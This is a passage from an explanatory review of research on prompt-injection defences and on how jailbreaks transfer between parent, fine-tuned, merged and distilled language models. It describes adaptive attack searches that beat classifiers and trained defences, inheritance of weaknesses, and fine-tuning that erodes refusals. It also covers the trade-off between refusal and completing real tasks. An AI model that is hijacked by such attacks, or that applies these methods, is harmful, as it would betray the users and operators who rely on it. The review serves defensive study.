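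| Protect AI: classifier | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON: runs the agent twice | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard: classifier | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The medians leave out scenarios in which the search never succeeded. MELON and PIGuard both stopped the fixed attack completely, but the search beat them in most scenarios. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, the planted text must have caused them. On another model, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked and in 95% when the attacker did, because the search could then produce text that had no effect in the second run.

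The classifiers failed because many successful injections looked like routine office notes, with no obvious attempt to override anything, and a filter that blocked them would also have blocked many real notes. An attacker who can see when each layer fails will look for text that passes both. The failures are then related, which makes the calculation that multiplied two small failure rates unreliable.

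People did better than the programs. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants together succeeded in all 29. This comparison somewhat favours the humans, because hundreds of people could attempt a scenario that the program attempted once. The best individual participant who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

### What defenders can say in reply

One reply is that the attackers had unusually good conditions. When attacking the classifiers, they could see the confidence score and use it to improve the next attempt. A company can keep that score secret, limit attempts and close accounts. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that they did not set out to measure how hard each defence was to break. But they think a defence gives no real security if it can be broken with a day's work on rented computers, and most of their successful searches needed fewer than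 a hundred queries. Their standard seems right for a bank or an email assistant. For the shop, having to start a hundred suspicious chats to get a £45 refund may deter most people, unless an attacker who succeeds can publish the method.

A second reply is that some models are much harder to attack than others. GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed attack even without an extra defence. The search succeeded against it in 75% of scenarios, after a median of 58 queries, but against Gemini 2.5 Pro it succeeded in every scenario, after a median of 13. On one Slack task, 28.8% of human participants' submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash and at most 0.5% against GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would defeat GPT-5 Mini as well, but the difference shows that a company's training can multiply the attacker's work. On a travel task, the recorded share for GPT-5 was 0.0%,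 which means that fewer than about one in 2,000 submissions succeeded. The true share may not have been zero, because the paper also reports that competitors defeated every challenge.

The third reply is to accept the criticism and change the training. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, training produced real robustness only when developers kept generating new attacks against the model during training. Several groups have since used automated attackers to build defences for language models, and they now test those defences with searches like the one that broke Meta-SecAlign. How well these defences work depends on which attacks the automated attacker finds.

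### Why more attacks can make a weaker defence

He and colleagues compared two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Each uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write injections, rewarding it when an injection works. The researchers ran both on 560 practice tasks against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. PISmith hijacked the agent on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer. They then retrained the agent on each collection and tested it against three attacks it had not seen: a fixed attack that imitates the markers of a chat template, and two searches, TAP and GENETIC, that keep rewriting the injection for about 250 attempts.

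The agent retrained on the larger collection was hijacked on 47.5% of the test tasks under the most successful of the three attacks, compared with 27.5% for the agent retrained on RL-Hammer's injections. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with a second way of retraining, in which the agent imitates recorded correct behaviour. The table gives the number of test tasks, out of 40, on which the most successful attack worked. The last column is for injections from the team's own tool, PIPETTE.

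| Model and retraining method | RL-Hammer's injections | PISmith's injections | PIPETTE's injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons, but two of those differ by only one or two tasks. The main result therefore rests mostly on a single comparison, 19 tasks against 11. The researchers also picked the 40 tasks because fixed attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates would probably be lower on a random selection.

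The proposed explanation is that an attack tool gets the same reward for repeating a trick as for finding a new one. If it finds, for example, that the agent obeys text saying the user's task is already finished, it reuses the trick on other tasks. An agent retrained on thousands of rewordings of that trick learns to ignore it, but may still obey text disguised as a normal step in its workflow, because none of the attacks it was retrained on were similar.

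Both tools try to encourage variety, but they measure it by wording. The RL-Hammer paper reports that its attacker met the variety requirement by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. *AutoPI* (2026), which presents another automated attacker, cites this problem and reports the variety of techniques as a separate result.

PIPETTE measures variety by technique. One language model describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. The software condenses these descriptions into a dictionary of 32 basic techniques. Another model then grades how fully the dictionary explains a new injection, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attacker receives an extra reward of

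success × (1 − explained share),

where success is 1 or 0. A working injection with a new technique earns nearly the full bonus, a reworded old one earns almost nothing, and nonsense earns nothing because it does not work. The software rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps, so a new technique soon stops being new.

He and colleagues checked the explanation by using the same grade to measure how well the techniques in each collection accounted for the imitation-template attacks, which none of the tools had produced. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20 and PISmith's stopped improving early, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. This fits the idea that the first two tools kept collecting copies. But nobody has checked the grader against human judgement, and He and colleagues do not claim that narrow coverage is the only cause. PIPETTE's collection was also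 the largest on both models, with 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B, so we can't tell whether it succeeded because of variety or volume. Comparing PISmith with RL-Hammer can separate the two, but the numbers in that comparison are small.

### How far the retrained agents hold

The complete PIPETTE method also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the latest tool result contains an instruction and whether the planned action serves the user's request. He and colleagues compared agents trained this way with earlier trained defences. They tested attacks on the 40 difficult tasks and ordinary work on 97 clean tasks. SecOPD, one of the earlier defences, trains a model to match a teacher that sees the same conversation without the planted text.

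| Model and defence | TAP | GENETIC | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 7.5% | 17.5% | 40.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 29.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 0.0% | 2.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, none | 40.0% | 70.0% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, built-in hierarchy only | 50.0% | 92.5% | 50.5% |
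| GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% | 49.5% |

This is the best answer so far to Nasr and colleagues, but the attackers were weaker than theirs. GENETIC comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, where Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the candidate attacks and had up to 800 queries. Here a model with 4 billion parameters wrote them and had 248. It hijacked the unprotected Llama model on only 17.5% of tasks, whereas the original search hijacked a larger Llama on every scenario. Both searches learned from the agent's responses, but their standard instructions included nothing about how PIPETTE works, so they were not fully adaptive attackers that know the defence and design around it. Against MELON, that knowledge raised the attack success rate from 76% to 95%. PIPETTE has not yet faced such a test, so its low rates only show resistance to a persistent attacker of modest skill.

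The method also runs only one round of attacks on the original model and retrains it once, so it would miss weaknesses that appear only in the retrained agent. He and colleagues leave repeated rounds to later work, and suspect that their tool would find too few successful attacks on the retrained agent to learn from.

Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* concludes that a vendor's count of successful test attacks is less useful to buyers than the number of distinct techniques, the result after hundreds of attempts, and the share of real tasks that the protected agent still completes.

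### Refusals and unfinished tasks

A model can lower its attack success rate by refusing more often. Refusal is the right response to a jailbreak, because the request itself is harmful, but refusing when someone has planted an instruction stops the attack and also fails an innocent user. For example, if the shop's assistant closes the chat whenever a delivery note looks strange, it prevents theft, but the customer with the broken kettle doesn't get a refund.

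This problem is clearest with filters, because most of them discard the whole document they flag. When He and colleagues attacked Qwen3-4B with imitation templates, 0.2% of attacks succeeded against PromptGuard, but the agent completed 16% of the users' tasks. With the agent trained with PIPETTE, 1.4% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 58% of the tasks. When no attack was present, the Protect AI and PIGuard classifiers reduced the share of tasks Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39% in tests by Nasr and colleagues.

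Retraining can do similar damage. Llama-3.1-8B originally completed 40% of ordinary tasks, but only 15% after it was trained by imitation on RL-Hammer's collection, and 30% after reinforcement learning. He et al. suggest that part of the problem is basing the reward only on the final outcome. An agent that ignores the planted text but stops too early gets zero, just like an agent that sends the attacker money, so the reward doesn't show which step was wrong.

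PIPETTE therefore also scores each token. During training, the developer knows exactly where the planted text is, and can compute

score = log [ p(token | told to ignore the planted text) / p(token | told to obey it) ].

A positive score marks a token that belongs to the user's task, and a negative score marks one that serves the attacker. On Qwen3-4B, retraining on the outcome alone lowered ordinary task completion from 61.9% to 59.8%. Adding the checks before each action brought it to 60.8%, and adding the token scores brought it to 65.0%, slightly above the original model. Training a model to resist attacks therefore doesn't have to reduce ordinary task completion, at least on small models and simulated tasks.

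Training a model to resist jailbreaks also makes it refuse some harmless requests. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model that refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests in the company's tests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. A company could train the model to refuse more of the harmful requests, but it would then refuse more of the harmless ones too. The right balance for a shop that sells kettles is different from the right balance for a service that answers questions about chemistry.

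## The view that models inherit weaknesses from their ancestors

The shop's assistant descends from a published chat model that anyone can download and attack on their own computer. An attacker who does this gets unlimited attempts, can inspect the model's internal numbers, and doesn't set off the shop's alarms. If the resulting prompts also work on the assistant, the shop gains little from limiting how often customers can open a chat. Tan and colleagues tested how often such prompts carry over, and their study is the main evidence that models inherit weaknesses from their ancestors.

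### What fine-tuning leaves in place

Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and adjusts them:

child's weights = parent's weights + Δ,

where Δ is the change that the new training makes. The inheritance view assumes that Δ is small. When a model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. These numbers encode features of the text, and some of them influence whether the model refuses. With a small Δ, parent and child should have similar hidden states for the same prompt. A jailbreak that moves the parent's hidden state out of the region where it refuses should then do the same to the child's.

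Tan and colleagues draw on earlier findings that safety-related information occupies particular parts of a model's hidden state, and that harmless fine-tuning largely preserves those parts. There is a precedent in image recognition, where altered images that fool a model often fool its fine-tuned versions too, and some attacks exploit layers that barely change during fine-tuning. But when Tan and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with five of its fine-tunes, they could not identify any layers that clearly stayed the same. A weakness that survives fine-tuning in a language model therefore probably isn't located in a few unchanged layers.

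### Attacks built on eight parents

The study first appeared in December 2025 and has since been revised. It used eight released chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters as parents. The researchers fine-tuned each parent separately on five public datasets, producing 40 descendants: two datasets contained general instructions, two contained programming tasks and one contained maths problems. They developed jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests using the parents, then sent the finished prompts to the descendants. In the main test, the attacker could not adapt to the descendants' answers because it never saw them.

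The transfer success rate is the share of all prompts that work on both models. If 60 of 100 prompts work on the parent and 30 of those also work on the child, the rate is 30%. Dividing this by the success rate on the parent, 60%, gives the share of prompts working on the parent that also work on the child, which is 50%.

The table shows results for Zou and colleagues' suffix search and for PGP, an attack that Tan and colleagues designed for this setting. The last column gives results for an attack that translates the request into another language and requires no access to the parent. Rates for descendants are averages over the five fine-tunes.

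| Parent | Suffix search, on parent | Suffix search, on parent and child | PGP, on parent | PGP, on parent and child | Translation, made without the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45% | 24.4% | 87% | 69.6% | 17.4% |
| Llama-2-13B | 24% | 9.4% | 82% | 62.6% | 25.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 34% | 12.4% | 96% | 75.8% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 43% | 17.2% | 100% | 89.0% | 17.4% |
| Qwen-7B | 48% | 17.8% | 92% | 71.0% | 11.0% |
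| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 30.0% | 100% | 86.2% | 19.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 64% | 24.4% | 100% | 67.2% | 14.2% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 72% | 39.6% | 99% | 85.6% | 21.2% |

Roughly 36% to 56% of the suffix-search attacks that worked on the parent still worked after fine-tuning, compared with roughly 67% to 89% of the PGP attacks. Inheritance therefore depends heavily on the attack. A defender who replays ordinary suffixes that broke the parent can expect many to fail on the child, but those failures are weak evidence of how the child would withstand a stronger attack developed on the same parent.

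Access to the child still helps an attacker who uses the suffix search. Suffixes built on the fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B succeeded 47.4% of the time, about twice the rate for suffixes built on the parent. PGP beat both rates without access to the child, although it also used other fine-tunes of the same parent.

A language model judged all these answers. To check its judgments, two people read 50 of the PGP successes on one Llama-2-7B descendant. They found specific, usable harmful content in 37 and vague or incomplete content in the other 13, so about a quarter of the counted successes on that model would have given an attacker little of use.

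### Own parent or somebody else's

Prompts that transfer well from a model's parent might also work on unrelated models, so high transfer alone doesn't show that ancestry matters. Tan and colleagues therefore also built attacks on each of the other parents. Their most direct evidence for inheritance is that, with the suffix search, prompts from a model's own parent consistently transferred better than prompts from unrelated models.

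The scoring complicates this comparison because a prompt counts only if it works on its source model. The suffix search worked on only 24% of requests to Llama-2-13B, so prompts from that model could not score above 24% on any target, related or not. The difference between two sources may therefore partly reflect how hard each one was to attack.

PGP largely avoids this problem because it succeeded on at least 82% of requests to every parent. Prompts from the matching parent usually transferred best, but many of the success rates for prompts from unrelated parents exceeded 60%. Prompts built on Qwen-7B even worked better on a fine-tune of DeepSeek-7B than on a fine-tune of Qwen-7B. Prompts from Llama-2-13B, however, averaged only about 37% on the descendants of other models.

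The translation attack, which does not require access to the parent model, succeeded 25.4% of the time on the descendants of Llama-2-13B, compared with 9.4% for suffixes built on the parent. It exploits a gap in safety training that many models share, and on these descendants that gap was more useful to an attacker than the inherited weakness the suffix search had found. On most of the other models, the suffixes did better.

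Another apparent counterexample supports inheritance. Tan and colleagues list a version of the suffix search among the methods that use no knowledge of the parent, but it built its suffixes on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B. The method therefore did use the parent when it reached 40.2% on the descendants of Llama-2-7B. It reached only 0.6% on the descendants of Llama-2-13B, which Meta released under the same name but trained separately. It did better on fine-tunes of DeepSeek-7B (19.0%) and Baichuan2-7B (21.8%), which come from other companies. Llama-2-13B resists suffixes more than most of these models, which accounts for some of the difference. Still, a defender who judged ancestry by the Llama 2 name would have predicted the wrong result.

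### Predicting survival from the parent alone

If the inherited features explain transfer, the parent's hidden states should predict which attacks also work on its descendants. Tan and colleagues tested this with probes, which are simple linear classifiers. They ran jailbreak prompts through the parent, recorded its hidden states, and labeled each prompt by whether it worked on both the parent and a fine-tuned descendant. They trained the probes using some descendants and tested them on another left out of training.

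For Llama-2-7B, accuracy rose through the early layers and levelled off at about 75% or higher from around the fifteenth layer. It stayed there when the descendant left out had been trained on maths and the others on general instructions or code. The other parents showed a similar pattern. The parent's response to a prompt therefore carries information about models the probe has never seen.

That information may be less specific than whether an attack survives fine-tuning. Under the study's formula, a prompt that fails on the parent gets the same label as one that works on the parent and fails on the child. If the training data contain many failures on the parent, the probe can score well partly by recognising attacks that work at all. An accuracy of 75% also means that one prediction in four is wrong, so if the shop used such a probe to discard attacks before testing its assistant, it would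 miss some that work.

### Adapters, further training and compression

The main experiment used ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every weight. Tan and colleagues also tested PGP on descendants made in other ways, using one general instruction dataset for all of them. The rates below are averages over the eight parents.

| How the descendant was made | Average transfer success rate |
|---|---|
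| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75% |
| Adapter on unchanged parent weights | 77% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning from human preferences | 67% |
| Fine-tuning, then compression to 8 bits per weight | 76% |
| Fine-tuning, then compression to 4 bits per weight | 74% |

The parent's weaknesses unsurprisingly remained, since the adapters were only about 0.06% of the size of the full model and the parent's weights stayed frozen. Compression made almost no difference on average. Results for individual models rose by up to six points or fell by up to five, but each is based on 100 requests, so changes of that size may be due to chance. Watermarking, which slightly biases a model's choice of words so that its text can be traced, had no clear effect either.

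Reinforcement learning lowered the rate for all eight parents, by between five and thirteen points. The reward came from a general model of human preferences, and the training was not designed to resist these attacks. Further training can therefore reduce an inherited weakness. It is not known how much of the weakness a determined company could remove by attacking its own fine-tune and retraining on the results, since none of these descendants had that kind of training.

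Several smaller tests support the same conclusion. For Llama-2-7B, changing the learning rate, the number of passes through the data or the prompt format used in fine-tuning made little difference. The other prompt format gave 73% instead of 69%. Attacks built on one fine-tune of Llama-2-7B also worked at moderate rates on its other fine-tunes, so an attacker may not need the base model. For two models with 70 billion parameters, the rates ranged from 52% to 64%, but the researchers used only adapters at that size and warn that full fine-tuning might give a different result.

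### Hiding the parent's internal layout

Most existing defences did little against PGP. A filter that rejects unnatural-looking text blocked nothing, because the prompts read like ordinary language. Adding 1,000 examples of harmful requests and refusals to the fine-tuning data lowered the attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B's descendants from 69.6% to 66.6%. Circuit Breakers, the training method that Nasr and colleagues later defeated completely, lowered it to 54.6%.

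Tan and colleagues propose PGP-Guard, which a developer applies to the parent before fine-tuning it. The developer secretly reorders some of the model's internal units and rescales others, choosing the changes so that they cancel out. For every input x,

answer(x; altered parent) = answer(x; original parent).

The developer then fine-tunes the altered copy and keeps the changes secret. Attackers still have the original parent, but its internal layout no longer matches that of the copy used to make the child. Across the eight families, PGP's transfer success rate fell from 63–89% to 16–34%. Ordinary performance changed little. Accuracy on maths problems went from 28.3% to 29.3%, and the share of generated Python code with valid syntax went from 83.1% to 80.0%.

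The size of this improvement is hard to explain. The altered parent answers every prompt exactly as the original does, so every attack on the original also works on it. Any protection must therefore arise during fine-tuning. Reordering the units should not affect ordinary training, because each unit would learn the same thing in a different place. Rescaling can affect it, because the same training step has a different effect on large and small weights. Rescaling may therefore change the result of fine-tuning, but that does not obviously explain why so much of the weakness disappears while the model's useful behaviour stays almost unchanged. Another team should repeat the experiment before developers rely on it.

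The researchers also simulated an attacker who knows the defence and guesses the secret changes. The best of ten guesses averaged 29.9% across three parents, only slightly above the 25% PGP achieved against the defence without guessing. They acknowledge that an attacker who obtained the protected weights could closely approximate the secret changes. An attacker could also switch to a method that doesn't depend on the parent, such as translation.

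### Merged models

In one common method of merging, the developer adds together the changes that two fine-tunes made to the same parent:

merged weights = parent's weights + α₁Δ₁ + α₂Δ₂,

where α₁ and α₂ set how much of each change to include. If both fine-tunes stayed close to the parent, the merged model should be close to it as well and might share its weaknesses.

Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, tested this on merged descendants of six of the same chat models. They built attacks on merges of three out of five fine-tunes and tested them on merges of the other two, repeating this for all ten possible splits. Without an attack, none of the merged models complied with harmful requests. The attacks succeeded on 61.3% of requests for descendants of Llama-2-13B and 89.1% for descendants of DeepSeek-7B, with rates for the other four parents' descendants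 in between. On one set of merges, the success rate stayed between 58% and 68% across six merging methods, and compressing the models hardly changed it.

These figures are not comparable with those from the earlier study, although both papers use the name "transfer success rate". Zhe and colleagues count every success on the target, whether or not the prompt works on the parent. In the example with 100 prompts, another ten that worked only on the child would raise their rate from 30% to 40% but leave the other study's rate unchanged. The two studies share authors, fine-tuning datasets and several parent models, so the second extends the first but does not independently confirm it.

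In the merging study, attacks built on one parent's merges were much less successful on merges from other parents, whereas PGP's success rate often exceeded 60% on unrelated models. How much ancestry matters therefore depends partly on how closely an attack is fitted to one family.

The individual fine-tunes in the study were substantially less vulnerable to the attack than the merged models, although they descend from the same parent, and a simple account of inheritance doesn't explain this difference. Zhe and colleagues suggest that merging disturbs the safety training that had kept the parent's harmful abilities in check. Alternatively, the attack may have been better suited to merges because the researchers built it on them. In either case, testing each component separately would have made the hobbyist's merge look safer to the shop than it was.

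### How far these families resemble real ones

Tan and colleagues call the parents "pretrained", but all eight were finished chat models with safety training. The experiments therefore show that descendants inherit weaknesses from released chat models, but cannot show whether those weaknesses came from pretraining or from safety training. This matters to a company that starts from a base model and does its own safety training, because it would inherit only the weaknesses from pretraining. The merging study has the same limitation, since it attributes the weakness to the "pretrained backbone" but its parents were also chat models.

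The descendants were also close to their parents. In the main experiment, each fine-tune made one pass through its dataset at a low learning rate, which took about 45 minutes on eight graphics processors for a 7-billion-parameter model. Every descendant was one generation from its parent, or two for the merges. The shop's assistant has been through a merge, further fine-tuning on customer conversations, and compression. The vendor also trained it partly on answers from another company's model, which may have changed its behaviour in ways these experiments did not test. Δ may grow at each step, and the experiments did not measure how quickly inherited weaknesses fade over several generations.

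### When fine-tuning weakens refusals

A descendant can also have weaknesses that its parent doesn't, and the transfer success rate excludes these by design. Suppose that, in addition to the 30 prompts that work on both models, 20 work only on the child. The transfer success rate is still 30%, but 50 of the 100 prompts work on the child. A team that tests only the attacks known to work on the parent would miss 20 of those 50.

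*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* reports that fine-tuning the chat version of Llama-2-7B on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers raised its harmfulness score from 0% to 75%. More worryingly, fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the score. The researchers grouped the questions in Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, by how similar their hidden states were, and chose 100 from a group that asked for lists. Fine-tuning on these raised the score to 56.33%, and a similar selection from another dataset, Dolly, raised it to 68.67%. A model fine-tuned this way may answer a harmful request without a jailbreak suffix.

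The proposed explanation is that when all the fine-tuning examples resemble each other, the model overfits to that narrow kind of text and loses some of its safety training. The same researchers also tested whether similarity between the fine-tuning data and the safety-training data matters. Companies seldom publish their safety data, so the researchers trained their own chat models from the base version of Llama 2, using safety examples that were either similar or dissimilar to the later fine-tuning task. The models with similar safety examples lost more of their protection, with harmfulness scores up to 10.33 points higher. This effect is modest compared with the jump from 0% to more than 50%, and a vendor who doesn't know the parent's safety data can't use this finding to choose a safer parent.

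The 100 harmless examples were deliberately selected, and most fine-tuning data are more varied. Tan and colleagues trained on much larger and more mixed parts of the same two datasets, and their descendants still refused almost all plain harmful requests. The suffix search is a harder test. When they ran it directly on the descendants, it succeeded at nearly the same rate as on the parents, with a difference of less than two points for five of the eight families and at most about six points for the other three. The merged models in the 2026 study also refused every plain harmful request.

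The most recent evidence suggests that careful fine-tuning on varied data can leave refusals largely intact, while a small and repetitive dataset can destroy them. These studies used models of at most 70 billion parameters, and mostly much smaller ones, so they don't show whether the largest current models are as fragile. The software vendor's support conversations might be closer to the risky case than the laboratory datasets, since thousands of messages about late parcels and broken kettles could be very similar as training data. The shop couldn't tell whether fine-tuning had weakened the assistant's refusals just by knowing its parent model, but it could find out cheaply by sending undisguised harmful requests to both models and comparing the refusals.

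### From one version to the next

Companies also release new versions of closed models, usually without saying whether they fine-tuned the previous version or trained a new one. Attacks might carry over in either case, because the two versions may have a common ancestor, similar safety data or both.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, ran an automated jailbreak search against 36 models, including xAI's Grok-2, Grok-3-Mini and Grok-4.1. The search saves some prompts that worked earlier and can include up to eight of them in the first batch of 24 for a new request. On Grok-3-Mini, the first batch contained a successful prompt for each of the 20 requests with surviving query records. On Grok-4.1, the first batch contained one for at least half of 24 requests, although one request took 465 queries.

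We would expect these results if old attacks still worked on new versions, but they don't establish it, because the first batch also contained new prompts and the query records don't separate old prompts from new ones. For at least half of the same set of requests, first batches were just as successful on Google's Gemma-2-9B and on GPT-4o-mini, so the records don't point to a weakness specific to the Grok line. The overall success rate doesn't help either, because the search continued until its judge accepted an answer and ended at 100% for every model. Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that results for different models are not independent, since later runs start with more stored attacks. The Grok-4.1 labels were also the least certain in their check of the judge. Three judges agreed on only 61% of 33 sampled answers, compared with 97% for GPT-4o-mini on the same benchmark.

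A company can also keep a new model from inheriting a weakness to attacks it knows about. OpenAI seems to have done this with famous role-play prompts, which often worked on GPT-4 but hardly ever on GPT-4o. To measure transfer between versions, a tester would have to take the attacks that broke the old version and send them, unchanged, to both the new version and an unrelated model that is about equally hard to jailbreak. Without the unrelated model, a high success rate could just mean that the attacks work on almost everything.

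## The view that measured similarity predicts transfer better than ancestry

Tan and colleagues found that some attacks carry over between models with no recorded link. A family tree doesn't show when this will happen. Some researchers instead measure how similar two models are, by comparing either their internal encodings of the same text or their answers to the same questions. The shop could compare answers even if its vendor refused to say where the assistant came from.

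### Which texts a model treats as neighbours

In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) compared internal encodings across 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They published a first version of the paper in 2025 as *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*.

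Comparing two models' hidden states number by number would be meaningless, because the lists differ in length and the same position can encode different things. The researchers instead asked which texts each model encodes in similar ways. They gave every model the same 10,000 harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset and recorded the hidden state at the end of each one, four-fifths of the way through the model's layers. For each instruction, they found the 100 others with the closest hidden states and recorded a link to each. The representation similarity of two models is then

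similarity = links that both models have / links that at least one model has.

If two models have four links each and share three of them, they have five distinct links between them, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. With 100 links per instruction, a similarity of 0.28 means that two models agree on about 44 of an instruction's neighbours on average, and 0.42 means about 59. Two models with unrelated encodings would agree on about one neighbour by chance. The researchers rarely saw a similarity above 0.5.

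This measure works for models with different tokenizers and different numbers of layers, but it requires access to both models' weights. The researchers chose the four-fifths depth because it predicted transfer best, so their results may look slightly better than if they had chosen the depth in advance.

### Strong attacks and similar models

To measure transfer, Angell and colleagues applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts. Each model answered every prompt ten times, for a total of about two million answers. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how harmful and useful it was. The researchers defined a jailbreak's strength on a model as the average of its ten scores, and its success as the highest of the ten. If one answer scores 0.9 and the other nine score 0, the strength is 0.09 and the success is 0.9.

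They then asked whether a prompt's strength on one model predicts its success on another. Given one prompt that succeeds on the target model, with a score of at least 0.5, and one that fails, the transfer measure is the probability that the successful prompt was also stronger on the source model. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every successful prompt was stronger on the source than every failed one. The researchers averaged the values for the two directions, so their 380 source-target pairs give 190 different results.

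No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. A defender can therefore treat high similarity as a warning, but low similarity doesn't rule out strong transfer. In a recorded talk, Angell (2026) described the overall correlation as loose. It was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, and the researchers suggest that it strengthens as models grow. However, only six of the 20 models are that large. They form just 15 different pairs, and three of the six are Llama models of the same size.

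The transfer measure shows which attacks to try first, but not how many will work. If only 20 of the 10,329 prompts succeeded on a target, the measure would still be 1 as long as those 20 were the strongest on the source. The measure is useful to a tester with a limited budget, but it isn't comparable with the transfer success rates that Tan and colleagues reported for fine-tuned models.

When Angell coloured the model pairs by family, pairs within a family were more similar than pairs across families. He thinks this is to be expected, because models in a family may share training data or learn from one another through distillation. Part of the correlation between similarity and transfer could therefore come from family membership, so the correlation doesn't show how much a similarity score would add for a defender who already knows the family.

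### Role-play, ciphers and images

Transfer also depends on the type of attack. Angell and colleagues found that persona-based jailbreaks transferred far more often than cipher-based ones. They suggest that natural-language attacks exploit encodings that many models share, while ciphers depend on the peculiarities of one model.

Ciphers may also fail simply because the model misunderstands the request. In an example from Angell, a model misread a harmful request with the vowels removed and gave a harmless answer about controlling another computer. Base64 attacks failed on GPT-3.5 for the same reason.

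Even role-play prompts differ widely in how well they transfer. According to Angell, one famous prompt worked extremely well on three to six of the 20 models, including some from the Gemma and Qwen families, but was not very strong on the others. A defender who knew only that persona attacks usually transfer would have been wrong about most of these models.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* uses a related idea to explain why image jailbreaks fail to transfer between models that accept both images and text. Models receive text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, but each model uses its own component to convert images into internal encodings. The paper proposes that attacks on the shared form of input transfer readily, while attacks on internal encodings transfer only when the two models' encodings have a similar geometry. This could also explain why Angell and colleagues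 found strong transfer between some dissimilar language models, since every jailbreak they tested was ordinary text.

### An objection about refusals

A listener at the talk raised a problem with measuring similarity on harmless text. A Llama model just before its refusal training and the same model just after would encode harmless instructions in almost the same way, but only the second would refuse harmful requests.

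Angell accepted that somebody could construct such a counterexample. He replied that similarity measured on harmless instructions is a weaker measure for this purpose, which makes it more striking that it predicts transfer at all. If the researchers had used harmful prompts, the measure might only have detected which models refuse.

This reply supports the scientific claim but doesn't help a defender whose model has lost its refusals through fine-tuning. Such a model might still encode ordinary instructions much as its parent does. The defender would then correctly infer from the similarity score that the parent's weaknesses remain, but couldn't tell from it that the model now answers plain harmful requests. All 20 models in the study had safety training, so the results don't cover this case.

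The study also provides little evidence about attacks that rarely succeed. Angell now considers ten answers per prompt far too few. When he sampled 10,000 answers to each of the 313 plain requests, some requests produced a harmful answer only once in several thousand attempts. Ten samples would almost always miss such answers, but they would occur in a public service with millions of users.

### Distillation from another family

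The correlation between similarity and transfer might reflect something else that similar models share, such as safety training. Angell and colleagues therefore made pairs of models more similar and checked whether transfer increased. Zou and colleagues had proposed this kind of test in 2023.

The new experiment used distillation between families. In each of three pairs, a student model learned to imitate a teacher:

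- Llama-3.1 8B taught Qwen2.5 7B;
- Qwen2.5 7B taught Llama-3.2 3B;
- Gemma-2 27B taught Qwen2.5 14B.

The researchers trained all of the student's weights in one pass over the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They never sent the teacher a harmful request. An attacker copying a closed model would also have reason to avoid harmful requests, since the provider might notice them and close the account.

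The training data also included 5,120 refusals of harmful requests, which the student had written before training began. Angell says these were necessary because training on the harmless answers alone destroyed the student's safety training. The abstract's phrase "benign-only distillation" therefore describes only what the student learned from the teacher.

Similarity rose quickly, then levelled off before the end of the pass. It rose from 0.28 to 0.42 between Gemma and the larger Qwen model, and by 0.10 to 0.12 for the other two pairs. Distilling a Llama model into a smaller one from the same family hardly changed their similarity. Angell and colleagues suggest that small models in a family have often already learned from the larger ones or from the same data.

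Transfer from student to teacher also increased during distillation in all three pairs. To measure it, the researchers selected the prompts that were strong on the student and averaged their success on the teacher. This average rose whichever threshold they used for a strong prompt. The increase was small for the smaller models and larger for Gemma and Qwen2.5 14B.

Neither the prompts nor the teacher changed, so the average could rise only because a different selection of prompts was now strong on the student. The student may have acquired new weaknesses, becoming vulnerable to more of the attacks that work on the teacher, or it may only have become resistant to attacks that fail on the teacher.

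Angell gave a clear example of the student becoming safer. The famous role-play prompt had an average strength of almost 0.9 on the student, Qwen2.5 7B, but the teacher, Llama-3.1 8B, resisted it. After training on Llama's harmless answers, Qwen began to refuse it too. Any role-play prompts that dropped out of the strong group for this reason would have raised the group's average success on Llama, since they had seldom worked there.

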